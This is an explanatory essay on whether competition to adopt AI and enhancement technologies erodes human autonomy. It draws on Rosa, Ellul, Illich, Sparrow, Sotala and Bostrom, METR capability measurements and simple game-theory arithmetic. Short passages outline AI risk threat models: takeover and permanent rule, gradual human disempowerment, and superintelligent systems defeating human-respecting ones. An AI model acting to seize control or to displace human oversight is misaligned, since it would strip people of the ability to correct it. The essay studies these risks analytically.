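# Could a race to adopt AI erode human autonomy? The acceleration argument and rival accounts of lost control

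## What acceleration, autonomy and lock-in mean

The acceleration argument holds that competition to adopt artificial intelligence and other fast-moving technologies can push people, one step at a time, into changes to their bodies, minds and social lives that few of them would have chosen. It draws on sociology, especially the work of the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa. It has no standard text, and the writers it draws on disagree about a good deal. Some writers who worry about the loss of human control attribute it to other causes, and others think that faster progress makes people freer. Much of the dispute depends on what counts as acceleration, as autonomy and as a change that nobody can undo, and these terms are easier to define with an example.

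### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed the engineers a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. (A pull request is a packaged change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the product.) The company paid for the AI tools and did not limit their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

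Output per head had nearly doubled by the tenth month. The email itself changed little. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first took up an AI tool, then kept climbing with use and reached double after roughly nine months. He and colleagues are cautious about the size of the effect because the tools weren't assigned at random, and they regard the result from such a well-equipped company as an upper bound rather than an average.

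Developers chose much of this. They decided when to start using the tools and how heavily, and 113 of the 564 in the main analysis never used them (though the data begin in early 2024, so some of the 113 may have left before the tools spread). Many programmers like the speed. One participant in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of what AI has made possible for developers, reported finishing "a yearly project in 2 months". The researchers had asked what AI let people do that they could not do before, which invites positive answers, but there is no reason to doubt the enthusiasm.

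Management set the target, the metric and the deadline. Some other firms also pressed their engineers from above. Coinbase, as He and colleagues note, dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. A less obvious burden fell on the people who check code. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review overtook human review in coverage within months, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Review had become the human bottleneck, the step still done at human speed that limits the pace of the whole process, so even engineers who never used an AI tool would have faced a longer queue.

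This makes it hard to identify where the choice was made. The target covered only merged pull requests, and reviewing shifted to machines through hundreds of separate decisions to write more code. The usual warning signs did not appear either, since engineers reversed or repaired merged changes at about the same rates as before. Suppose a competitor then sets the same target for fear of falling behind. The two firms are now in an adoption race, in which each adopts AI because the other does, even if both would prefer that neither had.

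### Rosa's three kinds of acceleration

Acceleration, in the broad sense, is a rising rate of technological and economic change, together with the faster social change and pace of life that come with it. Rosa (2013), in *Social Acceleration*, distinguishes three kinds. Technical acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of transport, communication and production. The acceleration of social change is a rise in the rate at which knowledge, institutions and relationships change. The pace of life accelerates when people fit more actions or experiences into the same amount of time, which seems odd because faster tools ought to give them more spare time.

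All of this happened at the software company. Writing code got faster, and reviewers got through twice as many items. The job also changed while people were doing it. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored went from near zero to about 90%, and use of Cursor, one of the two main tools, rose and fell within about a year.

None of these processes logically requires the others, but Rosa, Dörre and Lessenich (2017) argue in *Appropriation, Activation and Acceleration* that they reinforce one another in a circle. Faster tools change people's jobs, the changed jobs pack more into each day, and people with packed days turn to faster tools.

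Rosa and colleagues' larger claim is that the circle continues because a modern society, as they define it, needs growth, technological improvement and a high rate of innovation just to keep its existing structure. They call this condition "dynamic stabilization". In the economy, for example, a company that does not expand or innovate closes, and its workers lose their jobs. The state then collects less tax and spends more on support, and the government can lose its legitimacy in the budget crisis that follows. They compare such a society to a bicycle, which is steady at speed and tips over when it slows. Individuals, likewise, must run faster each year "just to stay in place".

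The theory does not depend on rising growth rates, because even a constant rate produces more change each year. If an economy grows by 2% every year, the amount it adds each year also grows by 2%, and so doubles about every 35 years. Rosa and colleagues make the same point when they say that steady rates of increase produce exponential curves.

In their account, two other forces keep the process going. Appropriation is the spread of markets into parts of life that used to be outside them, and activation is the pressure public policy puts on citizens to be mobile, enterprising and responsible for their own welfare.

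The economic part of the argument is familiar, and Rosa and colleagues cite the Greek crisis of the 2010s as an example. Greece is good evidence that contraction hurts a country built around growth, but much weaker evidence that such a country needs more speed in every other area of life. For science, art and politics, the essay offers parallels but does not demonstrate a mechanism. Rosa and colleagues write that refusing growth on principle would be "sheer madness", given the scarcity that persists in much of the Global South. They want a society that can grow when it has a reason to, but remains stable when it doesn't grow.

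### Autonomy and constraint

Autonomy is the ability to decide how to live, with acceptable alternatives and without compulsion or manipulation. A person lacks it if somebody forces or tricks her, or if every option except one is ruinous. For example, an engineer who dislikes her firm's target for AI use can look for a firm without one. Once every firm has such a target, she loses that alternative, even though no single employer took it away.

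A society, too, has autonomy when its members can decide together, through laws and institutions, how they will live, and have real alternatives to choose from. Deciding together is slow, and Rosa and colleagues argue that democracy has its own pace, which nobody can speed up at will. They also argue that people lose democratic control over the demands of growth once everyone treats those demands as having no alternative. In an interview, *Acceleration and Resonance*, Rosa raises the related possibility that structures now change too fast for people to analyse and understand them, and to plan.

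People can have personal autonomy without collective autonomy, or the reverse. Every engineer in a country might freely choose her own tools while the public has no say in how fast the economy changes. Conversely, a parliament might freely vote for a rule that leaves individuals very little choice.

Zantvoort, writing for the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, explains that autonomy is central to Rosa's critique because Rosa takes it to be the main value by which Western modernity understands itself. A modern society that undermines autonomy therefore fails by its own standard. Rosa's 2017 essay replaces autonomy with "resonance" as the opposite of an alienated life, meaning a responsive relationship with other people, with nature or with one's work. Somebody with plenty of options could still find the world unresponsive. This is a separate complaint from being compelled, and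 each needs its own evidence.

The acceleration argument is mostly about mild, cumulative compulsion. In this argument, a constraint is a change to body, mind or social life that a person must accept to keep a job, income, status or security.

- **Biological.** Rosa and colleagues describe insurance tariffs tied to devices that record steps, heartbeat or blood pressure. A customer who needs the cheaper tariff has to bring her body into line with it.
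- **Psychological.** They also write that people who are not ill increasingly turn to psychiatric drugs to enhance themselves. The constraint arises where a worker takes such a drug because she could not otherwise keep up, and so alters her mood or attention to suit the job.
- **Social.** At the software company, engineers who wanted to stay had to accept that a machine would often read their work in place of a colleague. Code review is also one of the ways programmers learn from one another, so more than a quality check was at stake.

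The categories overlap (a drug acts on the body as well as the mind), and the insurance example does not measure how many people are in that position. In each case, whether pressure is an incentive or a constraint depends on what happens to the person who refuses. The tariff is an incentive if refusing the tracker costs a few euros a month, but a constraint if refusing leaves the person unable to get insurance.

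### Lock-in and the kinds of dystopia

Most constraints are reversible, at least in principle. The technology chief could have withdrawn the target with another email. Lock-in means that a constraint has become very hard or impossible to reverse, and it can develop gradually without anyone intending it. He et al. cite research suggesting that sustained reliance on AI can erode the skills needed to evaluate and debug its output. A company whose engineers had lost those skills could still cancel the target, but could not easily return to its old way of working.

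The most severe outcome is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) equates losing humanity's potential with getting locked into a bad set of futures. Such a future may have no humans, humans without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

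Ord sorts these dystopias by who wants them. A topic entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, sets out the scheme:

- In an *undesired* dystopia nobody living under it wants it. Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, gives the example of a race for the lowest costs that leaves most people in bleak conditions on very low wages.
- In an *enforced* dystopia some want it and impose it on the rest. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard picture, and the entry suggests North Korea as an arguable real case.
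- In a *desired* dystopia most people want it, although it has lost most of what makes a civilisation worth having.

The acceleration argument at first seems to describe an outcome of the undesired kind, in which many reasonable steps lead somewhere nobody would have chosen. That classification may change, because people adjust their wants to the options that remain (philosophers call the result an adaptive preference). A population that had adapted thoroughly enough might approve of how it lived. The same society would then fall into different categories of Ord's scheme depending on which generation was asked.

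The word "unrecoverable" also sets a very high bar. Overloaded reviewers and intrusive insurers fall far short of it, and anyone who argues that such cases could lead to existential catastrophe has to explain the steps in between.

### How fast AI is moving

Whether people can notice and reverse a change for the worse depends partly on how fast things are changing. AI is changing fast, but it is surprisingly hard to say how fast.

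The best-known measure is the time horizon published by METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human needs to do it, that the model completes with 50% probability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length doubled every four months in METR's original series, which amounts to an eightfold increase per year.

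Individual estimates are uncertain, though. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the 12-hour time horizon estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

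METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), introduced longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse where success depended on judgment. Newsroom America reports that when asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

AI that helps to build AI is close to a pure case of Rosa's circle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. Its central estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the multiple on the company's own index as 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and relays METR's warning that the earlier period may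 have been unusually slow. The estimate also depends heavily on method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across ways of analysing the benchmarks, and only 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

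Data from daily work look different again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that the longest tasks on which agents succeed 80% of the time are about 16 minutes long for OpenAI, after an adjustment in the AI's favour, and about nine minutes for Google. The two results are compatible, because an agent can finish nearly half of its three-hour tasks and still be dependable only on tasks of about 15 minutes. The shorter task length probably matters more to the reviewer with the doubled queue, because somebody has to catch the failures.

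### Five views of where this leads

Proponents of the acceleration argument expect a race to adopt AI to force people to adapt to one constraint after another, until they live in ways few would have chosen. Theorists of competitive selection hold that competition will determine what survives into the future, whether or not anyone wants it. In the gradual disempowerment view, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation in them. Writers on takeover and permanent rule fear that an AI system or a small group will seize control and nobody will be able to take it back. Advocates of faster progress reply that technology and growth give people more ways to live, and that slowing down would take away their freedom.

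## The argument that a race to adopt AI forces people to adapt

If some students take a pill that improves their exam results, a classmate who would rather work unaided may start taking it just to keep her place in the ranking. The Conversation's *Super intelligence and eternal life* uses this example to raise a larger worry about enhancement, which is the use of drugs, implants, genetic selection or other means to raise human abilities above the usual level. The worry is that an enhancement becomes harder to refuse as the advantage it gives increases.

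Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, comes closest to stating the whole acceleration argument directly. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and many of them say that each individual should decide whether to do so. Thomas replies that competition would undermine this choice, because anyone who turned an enhancement down could end up "socially and economically moribund". Everyone with access would effectively have to take part.

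To explain the psychology, Thomas draws on the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who holds that people already treat themselves as projects and experience the demands of the market as their own ambition. This would explain why people in a race might not feel compelled. It also makes the claim hard to test, because anyone who denies feeling pressure could have absorbed it.

Thomas thinks the process may end in a very efficient technological entity, descended from humanity, that serves no purpose a person today would value. This outcome is very different from people taking exam pills, so Thomas has to explain the steps that lead from one to the other.

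### Six premises

The argument has six steps, and different writers supply them:

1. People who adopt a useful technology gain an advantage. For AI, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) makes the point that machines can take a long time to learn a task at all, but tend to outcompete people quickly once they reach human level. Whoever uses such a machine shares in its lead.
2. People who abstain lose ground, even if they work as well as they did before. Thomas holds this about anyone who rejects enhancement in a competitive economy.
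3. The human part of the work becomes the bottleneck. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, gives the example of drone pilots. As the rest of the system gets faster, the pilot becomes its slowest part, and takes the blame both for poor performance and for morally questionable actions.
4. Pressure then falls on people to change. *Humanity's Next Leap*, a newsletter essay, predicts an "accelerated fusion of man and machine", since people could hardly keep their grasp on the world otherwise. It adds that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought in 2017 that such a "merge" was inevitable.
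5. Each step is rational for the person who takes it. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, argues that a person can have good reason to adopt an enhancement and also good reason to wish that nobody could.
6. Going back gets costlier as more people adopt. *Why we might freely relinquish our autonomy to AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports a study in which the cost of staying independent grew exponentially as more people followed AI.

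The argument depends on all six steps, and the weakest support is for the step from people being the slow part of the work to people being under pressure to adapt. Altman offered his view as a guess, and merging people with machines is only one way to deal with a slow worker. An employer could also hire a second worker, run the machine more slowly, or give the worker's task to another machine.

The evidence that reversal gets harder is also limited to situations where everyone benefits from coordination. In these situations, which the LessWrong post describes, a person who insists on deciding for herself leaves everyone else worse off. The post calls this "the price of others' autonomy" and suggests that it gives AI users an economic incentive to ban human independence altogether. When people work separately, one person's refusal harms the others much less, so the incentive to forbid it is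 weaker.

### The race in numbers

A small example shows when such a race harms the people in it. Two rivals split a prize worth 100 in proportion to their output. Each can adopt a technology that doubles her output but has side effects, such as lost sleep or a drug reaction, that are as bad for her as losing 10.

If neither adopts, each gets 50. If only one adopts, she produces two-thirds of the total output and gets 66.7, or 56.7 after her cost, while her rival gets 33.3. If both adopt, each gets 50 again, or 40 after the cost.

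| Who adopts | Prize stays at 100 | Joint adoption raises the prize to 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 each | 50 each |
| One | 56.7 for the adopter, 33.3 for the other | 56.7 for the adopter, 33.3 for the other |
| Both | 40 each | 55 each |

Each rival does better by adopting, whatever the other does, since 56.7 is more than 50 and 40 is more than 33.3. So both adopt, and each ends up 10 worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The advantage was a positional gain, which comes only from doing better than others and disappears when everyone makes the same move. Thomas quotes the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz, who compares this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe to get a better view.

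The trap disappears if the technology makes the prize large enough. If joint adoption raises it to 130, each rival gets 65, keeps 55 after her cost, and is better off than without the technology. They break even at a prize of 120, where the extra 20 exactly covers the two personal costs. The acceleration argument therefore holds only if the gains are largely positional or the personal costs are high.

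A race also won't start if adoption costs too much. With the prize fixed at 100, a lead is worth only 16.7, so neither rival would pay more than that. If joint adoption raises the prize to 130, rivals who start without the technology will both adopt it and end up worse off only if it costs each of them between 15 and 16.7, which is a very narrow range.

Winner-take-all markets widen the range of costs at which rivals adopt AI even though both would be better off if neither did. Sandberg points out that when most of the gains go to the fastest competitor, it can be rational to run at an otherwise wasteful speed, because slower competitors then drop out. If two rivals compete for a market worth 100, and the more productive one takes it all while equals split it, each will adopt at any cost below 50. At a cost of 45, both adopt and each is left with 5, compared with 50 if neither had adopted.

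The acceleration argument applies this over many rounds. Suppose a new technology arrives every year, doubles output and adds another lasting cost of 10, while the prize stays at 100. Each rival's payoff falls from 50 to 40, then 30, then 20, yet in every round adopting still beats holding out by 6.7. A rival who could earn 25 in another occupation would leave when the third technology arrived. The argument's concern is the autonomy of a rival who has no alternative and would keep adopting.

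Real cases are harder to classify. The prize is growing if the software company that doubled its output and its competitors can all sell twice as much useful software, but not if they are using twice as much code to compete for the same customers. The example also assumes that the person who decides to adopt AI bears the burden of adopting it. In a company, a manager may decide, shareholders may gain and a code reviewer may work the longer day. Adopting AI is then rational for the manager, but the reviewer did not choose it.

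### Why pressure falls on the slow part

Sandberg mentions Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a computing task, because some steps have to wait for others. The same arithmetic applies to any job with a part that stays slow. If *p* is the share of the original time that goes to the part AI can do, and *s* is how many times faster AI does it, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

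If AI does 90% of a ten-hour job 20 times faster than before, those nine hours of work shrink to 27 minutes. A person still needs an hour to do the rest, so the whole job takes 87 minutes, which is 6.9 times faster than before. The human share of the total time rises from a tenth to more than two-thirds.

Now suppose the person learns to do her hour's work in 30 minutes. Before AI, this would have cut the job from 600 minutes to 570, a gain in speed of about 5%. With AI, it cuts the job from 87 minutes to 57, which raises the speed-up from 6.9 to 10.5, a gain of 53%. The half-hour she saves is therefore worth far more to her employer with AI than without it.

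Even if the machine became infinitely fast, the job would still take an hour, so an employer would gain more by getting the person to work twice as fast than by buying such a machine.

This explains why an employer would want to press the person to work faster, but whether she can depends on which tasks fill her hour. Checking and deciding are the tasks most likely to remain with people, and they also suffer most from haste. Sandberg gives an extreme example. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which leaves just enough time for a telephone call. Between Islamabad and Delhi it takes only about five, so an accidental launch would leave very little time to deliberate. A faster human decision in such a case would not be a gain in productivity.

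Two people can also share some kinds of work. If the person's hour is spent reading sixty short documents, a second reader halves the time without anybody reading faster. The pressure to work faster is greatest where one person has to follow all of the work, as when an engineer checks a large change to a program. Even there, the calculation covers a single job from start to finish, and a business that cares more about accuracy than delivery time has less reason to hurry her.

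### Ellul, Winner and Illich

Versions of this argument long predate modern AI. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul published one in 1954. He was concerned with "technique", which, according to *Ellul and Technique*, he defined as all the methods that people arrive at rationally and that have "absolute efficiency" in any field of human activity. Examples include machines, management, propaganda and teaching methods.

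Ellul, in *The Technological Society*, argues that technique has taken over the choices that people think they make. Once they have measured two methods, he says, picking the more efficient one is no more a personal decision than noticing that 4 is larger than 3. Anyone who wants to use traditional or moral means must either keep their freedom and lose to competitors against whom they have no defence, or accept the technical method and win "by submitting irreparably to technical slavery". This dilemma is very close to the adoption game, which nobody applied to AI until half a century later.

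Ellul also thought that technique now grows almost without anybody directing it. Thousands of people make small improvements, as factory workers do through a suggestion box, and these add up until the next big step is nearly inevitable. He notes that atomic research had reached almost the same point in five countries by 1939.

Ellul's comparison with arithmetic is too strong, however. A method is efficient only relative to some goal, and people choose the goal. Ellul mentions firms that gave up higher output for steadier output. He treats this as one more improvement in method, but someone had to decide that steadiness mattered more. The technology chief who measured engineers by merged pull requests made the same sort of decision.

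Ellul's remarks on capitalism raise another difficulty. He writes that companies bought patents on new machines to keep the machines out of use, and concludes that technical progress would eventually crush capitalism because capitalism held it back. Capitalism has survived, and the shelved patents look more like evidence that powerful organisations can refuse a technology when it suits them.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner offered a looser account in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). In his view, societies mostly drift into dependence on technology. People adopt devices and systems one by one for sensible reasons, and nobody foresees their combined effects. By the time those effects are clear, daily life relies on the technology. Winner also described how people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. For example, a company might count merged pull requests because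 they are easy to count, and later come to regard merging them as the purpose of engineering. Drift can happen without competition, so it can explain dependence where the adoption game does not apply.

The Austrian-born social critic Ivan Illich supplied the best-known example, the car. In *Energy and Equity* (1974), he estimated that the typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car, including driving it, parking it and earning the money to pay for it, and travelled about 7,500 miles. That comes to less than five miles an hour, not much faster than walking.

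The figure depends on wages as well as the car's speed. By this measure, a lawyer who earns the price of a car in a few weeks travels much faster than a cleaner who works most of a year for the same model. The figure also doesn't show that drivers are foolish. Illich's larger point was that cars change the places people live in. Shops and jobs move to where drivers can reach them, distances grow, and people who would happily have walked now need a car to get to work. He called this a "radical monopoly", in which a type of product shuts out its alternatives and so becomes compulsory.

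Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people in a bombing campaign, took up a version of the argument in his 1995 manifesto.

Illich's example of the car fits the six premises well, except that the human bottleneck plays little part in it. Early drivers gained an advantage, walkers became worse off as towns spread out, and a city built around the car can't easily go back. But much of the gain was real. People could reach hospitals, relatives and better jobs, which in the adoption game means that the prize grew.

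### Sparrow's enhanced rat race

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow extends the problem to enhancements of the human body. He starts from the familiar annoyance of buying a phone or computer and seeing a better one come out within months. If enhancements improved as quickly, a person's brain could be out of date before she turned thirty.

The argument depends on the pace of progress. Sparrow says enhancements would have to improve about as quickly as consumer electronics, so that a model looks clunky after five years and embarrassingly old after ten. If they improve as slowly as psychiatry has, an enhanced person would have three or four decades before younger rivals outdo her, which is not so different from ordinary ageing. Sparrow sets aside the possibility that progress might accelerate into a "singularity", beyond which change becomes effectively infinite, because he distrusts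 the extrapolation behind it. He observes that computer hardware has improved exponentially, but cancer survival and the discovery of new antibiotics have not.

The argument also requires that people cannot update their enhancements. Someone with a powered exoskeleton can buy a new one, but parents who select an embryo get only one chance. A brain implant may work well only if surgeons fit it while a child's brain is still highly adaptable, as audiologists advise for cochlear implants in children born deaf. Surgery in adults can leave scar tissue that rules out later models. Cost is another obstacle, because the best equipment tends to stay expensive even as older versions get cheaper. A state that promised everyone nearly the best enhancements would have to re-enhance its whole population every few years.

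Under these conditions, Sparrow expects the time people spend at the peak of their powers relative to others to shrink from perhaps 20 or 30 years to two or three. They would work furiously in their early twenties and fall behind for the rest of their lives. People born a few years apart might differ in kind, with the younger able to do things the older could never learn. Parents would face a dilemma, since a child born later would get better enhancements, but a couple who waited too long would miss the chance to have a child.

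Some people could even end up worse off than if they had never been enhanced. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read because an implant connected her directly to the internet. The manufacturer then goes out of business, and she can no longer get batteries.

He adds two psychological harms, regret at not having waited for a better model and envy of people who have one. Longer life would make both worse, because people would spend more years out of date.

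In the adoption game, the trap disappears if the technology is valuable enough in itself, but Sparrow argues that people who want a better memory only for its own sake will still lose out to those born later when they compete for jobs and positions of responsibility. How bad this is depends on how much relative position matters to a good life. Sparrow relies on research suggesting that higher average incomes have not made people in rich countries correspondingly happier, and he acknowledges that this research is disputed. If the research is wrong, someone with an excellent but outdated memory may have little reason to complain.

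He also considers whether wealth created by newly enhanced people would reach everyone else through taxes, or whether each person's enhancement would make other people's more useful. He thinks both could happen but neither can be relied on. For instance, different generations of enhancement might be incompatible, like old storage devices and new computers. He thinks the danger is a reason to be wary of genetic enhancement and to design implants that surgeons can replace, but he does not call for a ban on any particular enhancement.

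This argument mostly doesn't apply to AI tools, since a worker can switch to a better model in an afternoon. But Sparrow notes that updates are often compulsory. A colleague may send a document that requires the latest version of Word, which requires a new operating system, which requires a faster computer. Most people who use AI at work face something much closer to this milder race than to one between generations of implants.

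### Sotala's list of human traits

The competitors Sparrow describes are still recognisably human, but Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, expects competition to change people until they no longer are. He begins with a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a new dish, and repeated the process. Strands that copied themselves faster outcompeted the rest. After 74 generations, the original 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220, because everything that did not help with copying had become a burden.

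Sotala thinks that human nature depends on similar limits in our environment, bodies and minds, and that technology may remove them. He lists six, roughly from the least to the most severe:

- People lack perfect knowledge of how to get what they want, and the willpower to do it. With both, they would see only one reasonable action in any situation and might no longer experience free will.
- People have separate minds. Direct links between brains could merge them into a group that outperforms any individual.
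- People cannot rewrite their desires. If they could, they might make themselves a little happier each time until they wanted nothing else.
- People cannot build superintelligent AI. Once they can, systems that do not respect human life might defeat those that do.
- People have to do their own thinking. They could instead hand over one mental task after another to programs until no conscious experience remained.
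- People cannot copy the best workers. If they could copy minds, the copies that worked hardest and acquired the most hardware would come to dominate.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the source of the outsourcing and copying scenarios.

Competition does not drive all six. Temptation could lead a person to make herself permanently blissful and do only what she needs to survive, but she would then lose to almost any rival, so selection would work against people like her. Superintelligent AI would remove humans without changing human nature. Merged minds and outsourced thinking fit the acceleration argument best, because each could give an adopter an advantage that others then have to match.

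The comparison with Spiegelman's dish is also imperfect. He supplied everything the RNA needed, so it could shrink and lose its other functions without any disadvantage. Human societies reward many abilities at once, and some, such as cooperation and judging character, help people compete. One reader commented below the essay that human development has so far gone the other way, towards greater complexity. Sotala argues that this holds only while the limits remain. Nobody can check that in advance, and he doubts that any world authority set up to control the process would succeed.

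### Do societies shape technology?

The main objection to this argument is that it assumes technological determinism, the view that technology develops according to its own logic and society has to follow. Historians and sociologists have found many cases of societies that could have built or used a technology but did not. Laws, public attitudes and economic arrangements affect which inventions people develop and how widely those inventions spread.

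Sparrow makes this objection even though he too predicts a rat race. Governments choose which research to fund, and many restrict research on human embryos. Most enhancements would need a surgeon, an engineer or a pharmacist, and the state already licenses these professions, so it could forbid them to offer enhancements that cause a race. He notes that people who call a technology inevitable are often asking for public money to develop it. He adds that arguing about the ethics of technology would be pointless for both sides if nobody could influence it.

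He thinks the rat race is a reason for people to use this power. He imagines asking someone whether she would adopt an enhancement that she could never update, if it were available, and whether she would prefer that it were not available to anyone. She might reasonably answer yes to both, and only a collective decision can give her what she prefers. A majority might then be justified in restricting everyone's freedom to enhance to protect the freedom not to.

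The usual reply is that competition narrows what societies can choose. Thomas is not a determinist, and The Conversation article describes technology and culture as shaping each other. But that culture is competitive, and states face the same pressure as students. The article cites work by DARPA, the American defence research agency, on "metabolically dominant soldiers", and warns that mutually distrustful states could turn the development of superintelligent AI into an arms race. Sandberg cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and safety work slows them down. In the model, the race tends to produce an unsafe system, and the danger increases when the teams can see one another's progress.

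The speed of change narrows the choice further. Societies usually learn to resist harmful ideas and products by living with them for a while. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) raises the possibility that AI will speed up cultural change so much that people have less time to build this resistance. Sandberg expects that officials will more often have to act before anyone has worked out a policy, because public deliberation still runs at human speed. But he also points out that fast computers make states more powerful, for example by letting them search for a person in real time. Governments may therefore get better at enforcing rules while struggling to decide what the rules should be.

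This reply accepts that people can stop a technology if they act together, so it does not revive determinism, but it holds that collective action is likely to work only in some cases. A parliament can forbid its country's surgeons to fit a certain implant, but it has no authority over clinics abroad, and the ban gets harder to defend as more patients come home with an advantage. With AI software, people can use a foreign product without travelling.

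## The view that competition, not choice, shapes the future

If one country bans an enhancement and its neighbours allow it, both policies can last for a while. But the neighbours might grow richer, attract the best engineers or win a war, and their policy would then spread even if nobody had been persuaded of its merits. Theorists of competitive selection think much of history happened this way, and that the long-run future may too.

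### How selection works

People, firms, states and machines behave in different ways, and some behaviour helps those who practise it to survive, grow or multiply. If their successors or imitators behave the same way, that behaviour becomes more common, whether or not anyone wants the result. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, traces life itself to this process of selection, because physical processes that tend to produce more of themselves eventually fill the space they have.

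A modest difference in growth is enough for one group to overtake a much richer one. Suppose communities that take long holidays own 99% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 2% a year. Communities that take no holidays own the other 1%, which grows by 5% a year. After about 159 years the two groups are equally rich, and after about 317 the communities without holidays own 99%. They do this without robbing or conquering anyone, and by then the communities with holidays are more than 500 times richer than when they started. The example assumes that the communities without holidays never start taking them, although people often do once they get rich.

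Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, uses selection to explain why technology can seem to develop by itself. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he argues that once one group gains an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt its methods or lose their resources to it. In his view, technology only gives people new options, and military and economic competition pushes them to take them. This pressure can also rise with the number of competitors. The University of Chicago describes a formal model of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work. In the model, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter.

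Dafoe can accept the historians' evidence that societies have refused useful technologies, because his claim is about which societies still have land and wealth a few centuries later. The claim is hard to test over short periods, since a defender can always say that selection has not yet had time to act on a society that refused. Some critics also object that talk of inevitable AGI deprives citizens of agency. Dafoe answers that people who want to change history need to know where the system will resist change, so that they can put their effort where its effects will last.

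### Bostrom's two futures

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues against the belief that evolution leads to better things. Life's progress from single cells to conscious, talking animals, and the longer lives and greater wealth of recent centuries, are weaker evidence for this belief than they seem. Even if life died out on 99.9% of planets before anyone evolved who could think about it, observers on the remaining planets would look back on an unbroken run of success. Progress could also stop, even if it was inevitable until now.

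Bostrom describes two futures in which life keeps getting more complex but loses what people value. In one, which he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, people can scan a brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer. Minds run this way, called "uploads", can copy themselves. Engineers then learn to separate mental abilities into modules and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that meet a common standard work together better, which creates economic pressure to standardise.

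An upload may then stop doing its own arithmetic and rent a better module for it. It may also hire a language module to put its thoughts into words and an executive module to manage its affairs. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, so they are outcompeted, and eventually there may be no complete minds left.

Bostrom worries that the machines that replace biological humans might all lack consciousness. He does not object to the replacement itself, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon. He compares unconscious machines to corporations and states, which people value only for what they do for their members. A world made up only of such entities could be immensely rich but have nobody in it to benefit.

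The scenario might not happen if the most efficient bundles of abilities turn out to be about the size of a human mind. For example, a mathematics module might work only with a language module made to fit it. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no good reason to rely on it, because the human design may be best only for minds made of neurons. He also assumes, without showing it, that modules could do all this work without being conscious.

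In his other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, minds stay conscious but give up humour, love, games, art and friendship because these no longer help them compete. Their remaining work might be repetitive drudgery aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

### Why present life may be exceptional

Bostrom describes people as being in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that their inclinations no longer fit the conditions they live in. People evolved to want sex and to want to raise children, rather than to want descendants for their own sake, and contraception now lets them have sex without having children. Few men spend their time donating to sperm banks, as they would if they wanted as many children as possible.

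He thinks that if technology and society stayed as they are, people would probably evolve a direct desire for offspring or a strong dislike of birth control. Culture might produce the same change sooner. He cites the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes contraception and whose women had nine children on average.

Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. Human reproduction is slow, but an upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would be an adult from the start. If the number of uploads doubled every week, average income would fall by seven-eighths in four weeks even if the economy doubled in that time, which is far faster than any economy has ever grown. Settling space would not solve this, because even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would gain resources more slowly than an exponentially growing population would use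 them up. Without limits on copying, Bostrom expects income to fall until uploads can rarely afford to copy themselves.

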